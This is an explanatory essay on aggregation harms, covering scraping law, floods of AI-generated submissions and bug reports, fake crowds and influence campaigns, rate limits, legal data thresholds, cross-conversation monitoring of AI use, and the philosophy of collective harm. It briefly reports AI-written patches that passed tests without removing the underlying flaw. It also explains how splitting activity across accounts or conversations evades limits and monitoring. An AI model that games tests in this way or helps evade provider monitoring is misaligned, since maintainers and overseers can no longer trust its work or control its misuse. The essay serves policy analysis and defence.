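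A user agreement may not cover someone who never logs in. In 2024 another federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data, which sells scraped data, from copying public pages while logged out. Robots.txt has given websites even less legal protection. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt file and so had illegally bypassed a technical protection for copyrighted work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. But in the European Union, copyright holders can use a machine-readable notice to opt out of automated copying for data analysis, and scrapers must comply. American courts have not settled the separate question of whether training a model on copied pages infringes copyright.

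Volume doesn't matter under the reasoning in *hiQ*, because the test is whether a page is behind a password. It did matter in an older case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). A company that compared auctions was making about 100,000 requests a day to eBay, which was at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The judge still ordered the company to stop, partly because others would do the same if the court allowed it, and together they could overwhelm the site. California's Supreme Court later made such claims harder to win by requiring evidence that the activity had damaged the computer system or was likely to.

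### The case for scraping

Search engines exist because crawlers copy pages, and most publishers want to appear in search results. Price-comparison sites help customers find cheaper goods by collecting prices from shops that might prefer customers not to compare. The Internet Archive's copies let people check what a company or government said on a page it has since changed or deleted.

Scraping can also expose false official figures. Between 2007 and 2011 the economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the web every day and found that Argentina's inflation was around 20% a year, more than double the official rate. A government that is misreporting inflation has a strong reason to refuse permission for such a project, as does a shop when reporters want to check whether it charges poorer neighbourhoods more.

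Restrictions aimed at AI companies can also shut these people out. They are more common on popular sites. *When Search Eats the Web* reports them on about 25% of the top thousand sites and 10% of the top million. Because the best publishers restrict access first, the material that remains open gets worse for everyone, including academics and small developers who cannot afford a licence.

### What makes a collection harmful

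Suppose a housing researcher wants to copy 50,000 rental advertisements to compare rents between neighbourhoods. At one page every two seconds, the job takes about 28 hours, and an ordinary server should handle that easily. Running it a thousand times faster would save the researcher about a day but might take the site down. If the site offers a bulk file, the researcher does not need to crawl it.

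The advertisements also contain landlords' names and telephone numbers. The study needs only the rent, size, neighbourhood and date, so the program can leave the rest out. The researcher should normally ask the site's permission and follow robots.txt. A refusal deserves less weight if the study examines whether the site helps landlords discriminate, since the site would then be blocking scrutiny of its own conduct.

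A burglar could use the same 50,000 pages to find empty flats, or a rival site could republish the advertisements to take the original site's readers. Even when the researcher's purpose is good, the risk of harm depends on what they keep. A table of average rents is useful for years and identifies nobody, while a full copy of the advertisements would still contain landlords' telephone numbers long after they had taken the advertisements down.

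## When does producing acceptable text in bulk do harm?

Mass content generation means making text, images or submissions in numbers no person would produce by hand. Even if every item is acceptable, the volume can overload the people who have to go through them and make a few people look like many.

### Why readers fall behind

A magazine editor who can read 20 stories a day but receives 25 falls behind, just as an overloaded court does. After 100 working days, 500 stories are waiting, and the backlog would be the same size even if every story were excellent. The only solutions are fewer stories, more editors or less time on each story.

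Delays begin before the editor is overloaded, because stories arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. If arrivals and reading times both vary at random, a standard result in queueing theory puts the average time between a story's arrival and the editor's decision at

1 / (20 − stories received per day) days

Writers wait a quarter of a day on average when there are 16 stories a day, and a whole day when there are 19. A 19% increase in stories therefore makes the wait four times as long.

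Editors normally keep up by rejecting bad work quickly. If ten of the 25 stories are obviously hopeless and each takes a tenth of the usual time, the day's reading takes as long as 16 full stories, which the editor can manage. But if an AI model polishes those ten until the editor has to finish each one to find its flaws, the workload is back to 25 full stories.

Something similar is happening to scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review. Researchers who started using language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Ambitious researchers may have adopted the tools sooner, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The study also found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but in AI-assisted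 papers it tended to accompany weaker work. Reviewers therefore have more papers to read and can rely less on the writing to judge their quality.

### Closures and caps

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions on February 20, 2023. That month it had received about 700 stories by people and 500 by machines. The machine-written stories were poor, but the editor, Neil Clarke, still had to pick them out, and he did not trust software to do it. He also refused to charge for submissions, because a fee would shut out writers who could not afford it. No one could submit stories until the magazine reopened the following month.

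In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. It said it had not seen a surge in new titles and that the limit would affect very few people. The limit still allows 1,095 books a year, so it is unlikely to affect anyone who writes their own books.

A cap can be much tighter when experts have to read every submission. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency said few people exceeded six, but anyone with seven good ideas now has to hold one back.

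Music services can accept a track without anyone listening to it. The French service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and about 60,000 a day a year later, when they made up roughly 39% of the new music it received. Deezer accepts these tracks but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. This protects listeners' attention without limiting uploads.

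### When the submissions are good

Overload is hardest to manage when the submissions are useful. The free program curl, which transfers data between computers, has billions of installations, so a security flaw in it can affect many people. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's lead developer, describes how the project handled reports of such flaws in September 2025. Three or four reports arrived each week, and a team of seven took hours to days to assess each one.

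The curl project had paid rewards for reports of genuine security flaws since 2019. Chatbots made it easy to send convincing but false reports in the hope of a reward, and Stenberg estimated in 2025 that only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

The nonsense reports then almost disappeared, but Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have helped reduce the nonsense, but AI models had also become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Their scores on one test rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source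 software* (2026).

The improvement left the team with more work. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, 200 arrived in the same amount of time in 2026. About five of the 100 were real vulnerabilities, compared with about 31 of the 200. The team therefore had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and 78% more reports to turn down (169 rather than 95), although many of those described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

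Good reports also take longer to check than bad ones, as Stenberg (2026) noted in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Many are hundreds of lines long, and the curl project now asks people in its disclosure policy to explain problems briefly and in their own words. In July 2026 the project refused vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers who pay for support, so that its maintainers could rest. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) admitted that attackers would probably stay active that month.

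The break did not end the overload. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (2026). The project then made low- and medium-severity reports public, so volunteers could help with them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project also limited each contributor to two unfinished code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

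People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter how someone found it.

### Thousands of flaws at once

Many other projects are in the same position. By October 29, 2026, the main public catalogue of software flaws had added 88,601 entries that year, 125% more than at the same point in 2025. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, says that the people who deal with flaws in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers.

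Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's models to search widely used software for flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed in early November. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Those figures come from a critical analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also counts 11,813 new findings since early September but only 15 new fixes.

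The true number of fixes is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the analysis against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had patched 629 flaws, or 12% of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported to them. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

The dashboard's headline figure of 37,966 findings is just as easy to misread, because it counts every crash or suspected flaw that Anthropic's model produced, before anyone checked them (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The confirmed 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, so it overstates how many reports were worth a maintainer's time. When curl's team assessed 34 reports from Anthropic, it found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and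 six were of low severity, while the other nine were still undecided.

Sending fewer reports is also risky, because a flaw that Anthropic keeps to itself stays in the software, where somebody else's model may find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that such rediscovery is becoming more common. From January 2027 the company will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and most others after 45. It also agrees a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending one project many reports, but this can delay publication. If a project agrees to take five reports a month, the sixth flaw has to wait, and the 30 days don't begin until Anthropic reports it.

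One remedy is to send a fix with each report, as Anthropic does where possible, but the maintainer then has to check the fix as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from earlier in 2026 on six complex vulnerabilities and found that the models rarely produced a complete repair. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws should be easier to fix.

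Checking findings before sending them may matter more than sending fewer. Cornelißen's much smaller service has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That is eight flaws per project, close to the average of about 7.5 for Anthropic's 5,087 reports to 680 projects, so the number per project can't explain the difference in fixes. Cornelißen credits verifying every finding and attaching evidence, though the projects he reported to may also have had more time or staff.

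An average of 7.5 reports understates each project's load, because the project also receives reports from everyone else. A researcher who sends curl one excellent report cannot know that it is the tenth that day.

### Inventing a crowd

Invented crowds can distort play counts and product ratings as well as public consultations.

In 2024 US prosecutors accused the musician Michael Smith of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs. At one point, they said, he had 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that would earn

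1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,307 a day

If one song had received all 661,440 daily plays, the streaming services would probably have noticed. Smith needed a huge catalogue to spread the plays thinly, and AI supplied it. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so the false plays took income from other musicians.

Fake reviews mislead shoppers in much the same way. If 40 customers give a kettle an average of three stars, 40 invented five-star reviews would raise the average to four. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce a detailed review from very little information. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Two commissioners objected that the agency had not shown that anyone posted them, and in December 2025 the commission withdrew its order. A subscriber who asks for one review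 could easily be a satisfied customer, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for one person to need tens of thousands.

The UK's vaping consultation was small compared with one held in 2017 by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. It received more than 22 million comments about repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Internet providers had funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, most of them using real people's names without their consent. The investigation did not find that the providers knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

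The regulator repealed the rules that December, and its officials said they had weighed legal arguments rather than counting comments. If so, the fake comments had little direct effect on the decision. But they hid what the public had said, because the two sides looked roughly equal in the totals. When the Stanford researcher Ryan Singel set aside form letters, he found that 99.7% of about 800,000 original comments opposed repeal.

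### What fake crowds achieve

Fake votes can change real people's opinions. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average, because the first vote encouraged others. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. A few early fake votes may therefore be enough to raise a score where people see it before they vote.

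AI-written personas can also persuade people directly. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments in a Reddit debating forum between late 2024 and early 2025. The accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Forum users award a point to anyone who changes their mind, and the researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments won points three to six times as often as people's comments. They dropped plans to publish after users objected to the deception. The comments worked because each one was persuasive, and their number mattered mainly because it gave the model more chances to change someone's mind.

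Most of the covert campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) achieved much less on social media. In one, people in several countries used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and drew fewer than ten reactions per post. The campaign mostly commented on its own articles. It did better when regional news sites published some of those articles, giving them a real audience.

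OpenAI also traced a batch of seven tweets that a Russian-linked user had generated with a single prompt. Six appeared on X under different accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, and the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that the size of an account's audience probably mattered more than AI writing. So generating another thousand tweets would not have helped much without accounts that people already followed.

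Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, described operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month, but the operators seem to have gone ahead without its help. The campaign videos OpenAI found had at most four views each. This evidence is incomplete, because the operators said platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

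The same user said the operators had filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo to make X restrict his account. X did restrict it, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. A thousand tweets achieve very little if nobody reads them, but this tactic needs only a moderation system that responds to the number of complaints. Fake plays don't need an audience either, since a streaming service pays for every play it fails to recognise as false.

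OpenAI's cases may make such campaigns look weaker than they are, because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and successful ones may be harder to detect.

### Google's rule on scaled content

Google updated its search rules in March 2024 to forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether AI, people or both wrote the pages. An earlier rule focused on automatically generated text, so a company could avoid it by paying people to write equally useless pages.

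A weather service might automatically publish forecasts for 5,000 towns. Each page helps people who live there, so the number is not a problem. Another site might publish a guide to the best restaurants in each of those towns, written by a model with no information about any of them. One such guide would be a poor article, but 5,000 of them look like an attempt to attract search traffic, and they push better pages down the search results.

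Google said the following month that the update and earlier work had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Google chose the measure itself, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. It must also infer a site's purpose from its pages, and it may misjudge an honest site that is large and dull.

Judging text by its purpose and value works better against spam than against overload. Most of the reports curl receives would pass Google's test, because their senders want to help and the information is useful. Yet the reports still exhaust the people who read them. Some other rules, including laws on bulk email and AI developers' policies on political messaging, take account of volume more directly.

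### Who gains from easier writing

The main argument against restricting AI-assisted submissions is that they let more people take part, such as a tenant who has a good complaint but struggles with formal English.

There is some evidence for this. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator was AI-assisted by late 2024. The proportion was 19.9% in areas with less education and 17.4% elsewhere. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied the same complaints and found that people who used AI were more likely to get compensation or some other remedy. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom probably write English as a second language.

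These findings suggest that AI helps people who find writing difficult. They don't show how many of those people would otherwise have stayed silent, and some may have saved time on a complaint or paper they would have written anyway.

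## How do rate limits and other numerical limits work, and what do they miss?

A rate limit, such as Amazon's limit of three new titles a day, caps how many actions a user or program may take in a given time. A computer can enforce it easily because it requires no judgement about what the actions are for.

### The token bucket

Many online services enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. Each user has an imaginary bucket of permissions, called tokens, and every action uses one. (These are unrelated to the pieces of words that AI developers also call tokens.) The bucket holds at most b tokens, and the system refills it at r tokens per second.

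Suppose b is 100 tokens and r is one token per second. A user with a full bucket can send 100 requests at once, but the system rejects the 101st because the bucket is empty. Ten seconds later the bucket holds ten tokens, so the user can send ten more requests, or send four and save six tokens. The bucket never holds more than 100 tokens, even after a week without requests.

In any period of t seconds, a user starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more. The number of actions therefore can't exceed

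b + rt

That allows 3,700 actions in an hour (100 + 3,600) and 86,500 in a day (100 + 86,400). The longer the period, the more the total depends on the refill rate rather than the capacity.

A fixed window is simpler. The system counts actions and resets the count at set times, allowing, for instance, 3,600 requests per clock hour. The average rate is the same, but a user can send 3,600 requests in the last minute before one o'clock and another 3,600 in the minute after. A token bucket would allow 220 in those two minutes. Fixed windows are also harder on honest users, because someone who runs out at five past one has to wait 55 minutes, whereas a token bucket would allow another request within a second.

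Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company controls traffic with token buckets but caps spending by calendar month. A customer with a $500 cap could therefore spend $500 on August 31 and another $500 on September 1.

Systems can also combine two buckets, one that limits short bursts and one that limits the long-term average, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes. If the user above also had a bucket that held 1,000 tokens and gained one a minute, the daily maximum would fall from 86,500 to 2,440 (1,000 + 1,440), and bursts of 100 would still be possible. When a request exceeds the limit, the system can delay it, drop it or give it low priority. Delay is enough to protect a server but does little against 10,000 fake comments, because they can arrive at any time before a consultation closes.

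Most rate limits exist to protect computers, and they are usually far too generous to prevent other kinds of aggregation harm. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for its Claude Opus 5.5 model allow 4,000 requests and roughly 300,000 words of output per minute. At that rate, someone could generate 10,000 comments to a regulator, each 200 words long, in less than seven minutes. Someone compiling a dossier needs far fewer requests. A hundred lookups about one person fit into the first burst from a bucket of 100, and the bucket is full again 100 seconds later, whereas a privacy budget never refills.

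### Ten accounts get ten allowances

The formula b + rt applies to each bucket, so limiting one person's total depends on knowing which actions come from that person. The textbook chapter notes that the limits of separate senders add up. With ten accounts, the user in the example could send 1,000 requests at once and 37,000 in an hour.

Systems have no perfect way to tell users apart. If a website limits each internet address, the readers in a busy library share one allowance, while a person with a phone, a home connection and an office gets three. Anthropic sets its limits for each organisation, so a company can't multiply its allowance by adding staff. New organisations may start with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history, so ten new accounts get a smaller total allowance than ten established ones. But honest start-ups also have to wait for higher limits, and a patient cheat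 can open accounts early and build up their history before misusing them.

Checking a phone number, payment card or identity document makes each extra account harder to get. If a false account that passes the check costs $5, a thousand cost $5,000, which would stop a prankster but not a large company. The checks also shut out people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee asking how to report a crime by their boss. The provider also ends up with identity documents that somebody could steal.

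Charging for each action works without knowing who owns which account, because splitting the actions among many accounts doesn't change the total. At one cent per comment, a campaigner pays $100 for 10,000 comments, which is very little for an industry trying to defeat a regulation. Charging $5 would raise the campaigner's bill to $50,000, but residents would also have to pay $5 to comment to their own regulator. Charges work best when each abusive action is worth very little to the abuser, as with spam.

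### Counting emails

Some laws also use numerical thresholds. A US criminal statute on spam, 18 U.S.C. 1037, punishes deceptive ways of sending bulk commercial email, such as breaking into someone's computer and sending "multiple" messages from it. The statute defines "multiple" as more than 100 emails in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year (FindLaw, *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail*).

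The longer periods catch people who spread their messages out. Someone who sends 100 emails every day never exceeds the daily number but passes 1,000 on the eleventh day. Someone who sends 33 a day stays below 1,000 in any 30 days but passes 10,000 after about ten months. Only someone who averages 27 a day or fewer can continue indefinitely without reaching any of the three numbers.

Sending more emails can raise the maximum prison sentence from one year to three. The thresholds are 2,500 emails in 24 hours, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Using false information to register 20 or more email or online accounts for sending the messages can have the same effect.

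Sending a large number of emails is not a crime under this statute without deception, because the deception is what makes the conduct wrong. A shop that openly emails 10,000 customers about a product recall does not violate it. The minimum number of messages prevents prosecutors from charging someone over a handful of deceptive emails.

### Different thresholds for different data

The US Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts foreign access to Americans' personal data. American companies may not sell large quantities of it to "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, or to people and companies tied to them. Some other arrangements, such as hiring a Chinese firm to store the data, are legal only with security measures. The thresholds, from eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), vary by a factor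 of a thousand:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

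The count covers the previous 12 months and includes every transaction between the same American company and the same foreign party. If a company sells one buyer health data on 2,000 new people a month for six months, the total reaches 12,000 and the rule applies. Deleting the names doesn't change the count, because the department expects that foreign governments can identify many of the people anyway.

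The rule also accounts for what data reveals in combination. A list of Social Security numbers alone does not count as linked identifiers, but a list that pairs each number with a name does. A list of home addresses counts if its heading describes the residents as active-duty military officers, but not if it describes them as fans of a television show. When a dataset contains several kinds of data, the lowest of their limits applies. A file of linked identifiers for 50,000 people is below the limit of 100,000, but adding health data lowers the limit to 10,000.

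Quantity doesn't matter for location data from certain sensitive government sites. Data from one phone that spends every working day inside an intelligence agency may be enough to identify someone who works there.

### Why sensitive data gets a lower threshold

If each record can do more harm, fewer records can do the same total damage. The department estimated sensitivity by asking how useful each kind of data would be to a foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit or blackmail. Its proposed version of the rule, published on govinfo, compares the data on seven characteristics, including what someone could do with the data, how easily the person it describes could change it, how hard it is to obtain and how long it stays useful.

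Genomic data has the lowest threshold because it identifies people, may reveal their health, and, unlike a leaked password, can't be changed. Fingerprints and precise locations come next, since they identify people accurately and computers can analyse them easily. Health and financial records can be just as embarrassing, but they vary more in form and are harder to interpret. Identifiers such as phone numbers have the highest threshold because they are widely available and reveal little until someone links them to other data, and an advertising identifier may stop being useful within eight months.

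The department then compared its ranking with more than 50 past security reviews of foreign investments. The smallest datasets that had led the government to act covered about 16,000 people for financial data, 85,000 for health data and 100,000 for identifiers. The department considered these figures consistent with its ranking, although it had ranked health data as slightly more sensitive than financial data and the figures suggest the opposite. The smallest case for each type of data depends heavily on which deals came up for review, so the figures are weak evidence either way.

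The exact numbers are even less certain than the ranking. According to the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the department asked the public for evidence about where to set the limits, but the replies mostly gave preferred figures. The department concluded that any choice more precise than a factor of ten would be too speculative. There is good reason to protect 1,000 genomes more strictly than 1,000 phone numbers, but nobody has shown that 10,000 is a better limit for health records than 5,000 or 20,000.

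### What a number misses

A count doesn't measure purpose, so a program that counts messages can't distinguish a hospital sending reminders to 10,000 patients from a fraudster sending 10,000 fake invoices. Lawmakers try to correct this by adding conditions and exceptions. The spam statute requires deception, and the data rule exempts some medical research, including certain clinical trials. Someone then has to decide whether a particular project qualifies, which makes the limit less simple to apply, and simplicity was part of the reason for using a number.

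Numerical limits also fall hardest on honest people who do a lot, such as scientists with more good ideas than the cap on grant applications allows. A blind user whose software sends many small requests may reach a limit sooner than a sighted user doing the same task. Raising the limit helps these people, but it gives abusers the same increase.

A program may also count the wrong thing. A hundred lookups could find one fact about each of 100 people, or 100 facts about one person. The 100 facts about one person usually reveal far more, because they can be combined. Counting lookups per target would distinguish the two cases. But the provider would then have to read the requests closely enough to tell who each one is about, and to recognise that "Maria Lopez" and "the teacher I mentioned" are the same person.

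Finally, a limit encourages people to split up their activity. One commenter warned the Justice Department that sophisticated actors would find a way around any threshold. The department replied that the commenter had offered no evidence, but its rule counts related companies separately, so ten subsidiaries could each sell health data on 9,000 people, or 90,000 in all, without any of them reaching the threshold of 10,000.

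The rule deals with this by also banning any transaction whose purpose is to evade it. The parent company broke the law if it divided the sales among its subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but the subsidiaries may not have if they made the sales independently for ordinary business reasons. This ban is a sensible way to back up a numerical limit, but enforcing it requires investigators, documents and a judgement about intent. A token bucket has none of these, so it gives someone with ten accounts ten allowances, whatever they intended.

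### Monitoring across conversations

People can split harmful work into requests that each look harmless. AI providers can respond with cumulative monitoring, by judging a user's activity across many requests instead of one at a time. A model usually has access only to the current conversation, but its provider may also have records of the user's other conversations, and of payment methods, internet addresses and timing that link accounts.

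In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude. Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to use Claude this way.

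Many of the requests were ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which a real analyst might ask for. A model that refused it would be useless for data analysis. The danger appeared only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

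Counting each account's messages would not have worked well either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each on average, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Total volume also varied greatly between the campaigns, with Anthropic attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Shared payment methods and similar traffic sent at coordinated times revealed the DeepSeek accounts.

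Monitoring did not prevent most of the copying. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was running, but by the time of the announcement the three companies already had their 16 million answers. Banning accounts one by one achieved little, because new ones replaced them. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, tightened checks on the kinds of account the companies exploited most, and begun sharing technical warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

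Anthropic has a stake in these accusations, since the three companies are its competitors and it campaigns for limits on selling advanced chips to China. It based the accusations mainly on its own records, which outsiders cannot check. The harm is also partly commercial. Anthropic argues that the copying threatens safety as well, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. That is plausible, but it depends on what the copier does with the model. Whether or not the accusations are true, a model answering one of these prompts had no access to the others.

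### The cost in privacy

A token bucket hardly intrudes on privacy because it needs to store only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update. Each request can be discarded as soon as it is counted. Limits over longer periods need longer records. For example, checking whether a company has sold data on 10,000 people in the past year requires a year of sales records.

Cumulative monitoring can require much more, because the provider may need to compare what people wrote. Users tell AI assistants about their illnesses, debts, marriages and legal problems. Searching months of these conversations for patterns also aggregates personal information, so a provider trying to stop people from compiling dossiers may end up with material for a dossier on every customer.

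Such records can identify the people behind accounts. Anthropic traced some of the fraudulent DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining metadata, which is information about requests rather than their content. It also matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a dissident or a journalist's source who had good reason to use a false name, and a government could demand the results.

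Monitoring will also flag innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusive campaigns. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 900 abusive accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts will be honest. A person should therefore look at the evidence before the provider closes an account, and the user should be able to appeal. But each review may expose the user's private conversations to a stranger.

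Providers can limit the loss of privacy by looking first at volume, timing and payment details, and examining conversations only when those suggest a coordinated campaign. They can also delete records after a fixed period and forbid staff to use them for anything else, such as advertising. The main drawback is that slow campaigns become harder to find. If a provider keeps records for only 30 days, someone who makes a few lookups about the same person each month will never appear to have made more than a few.

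How much monitoring is justified depends on the harm. Linking thousands of accounts may be justified to stop a campaign to copy a powerful model, but reading everyone's conversations to catch someone who writes too many product reviews is not, especially when the review site can look for fake reviews itself.

### Who should do what

A simple counter works best against harm that depends on speed or load, because the user's purpose hardly matters. A crawler that requests 500 pages a second will overwhelm a small museum's server whether it belongs to a thief or a historian. The counter can slow both crawlers without identifying who runs them, and it stores almost nothing about either person.

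The provider has to handle activity that spans conversations or accounts. If the campaigner requests each of 10,000 comments in a new conversation, only the provider can discover that the requests are connected. The provider also has to decide how long to keep records, how strictly to check identities and how people can appeal, because these decisions affect all users and no single conversation contains enough information to make them.

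The model is best placed to interpret a request. If the campaigner asks in one message for 10,000 comments under invented names, a counter records one request, and the provider's monitoring may not detect anything until the comments have been written. The model can detect the deception before writing the first one. When it works as an agent, it can also count its own actions, such as the pages it has fetched from a site during the task.

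A model shouldn't treat every user as suspect to compensate for missing information, because that would mostly hurt residents who want only one comment. The provider could help by giving the model a limited summary, for instance that the account has requested 4,000 similar comments that day. The model could then respond with a question about the purpose, without having access to the user's other conversations.

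A provider can't count what a user does with another company's assistant. A campaigner can write half of the comments with one company's assistant and half with another's, and neither company will know the total. The regulator receives all of the comments, so it still has to check whether 10,000 names belong to 10,000 different people.

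## Does a tiny contribution to a large harm count?

Suppose a campaigner collects 10,000 fake comments from 5,000 helpers, who write two each. No helper's two comments would change what a regulator believes the public thinks. It can therefore seem that none of the helpers did anything wrong, although together they misrepresented public opinion.

This reasoning assumes that an act can be wrong because of its effects only if it leaves somebody worse off, and that two more comments, or the fumes from one more car, leave nobody noticeably worse off. If both assumptions are true, no single contribution is wrong, however bad the total. The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls this the Problem of Collective Harm. It is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because their theory seems to excuse everyone who helps cause a terrible result.

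### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked the argument in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagines a village where 100 armed bandits arrive at lunchtime and each eat one of the 100 villagers' meals. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013).

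In Jonathan Glover's example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but all of them lose their lunch again, and each bandit still eats 100 beans. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. If 100 such acts together do noticeable damage, each one did a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies to someone who runs a heater during a power shortage and lengthens everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. It does not apply to elections, because a candidate who is already winning by 1,000 votes gains nothing from one more.

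In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers who used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned a switch 1,000 times to cause severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thought pain could get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer still inflicts a great deal of suffering in total. For readers who doubt that, he offered a principle that rejects the first premise. An act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". The principle also covers two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. It would be absurd to excuse both killers because neither shot made a difference.

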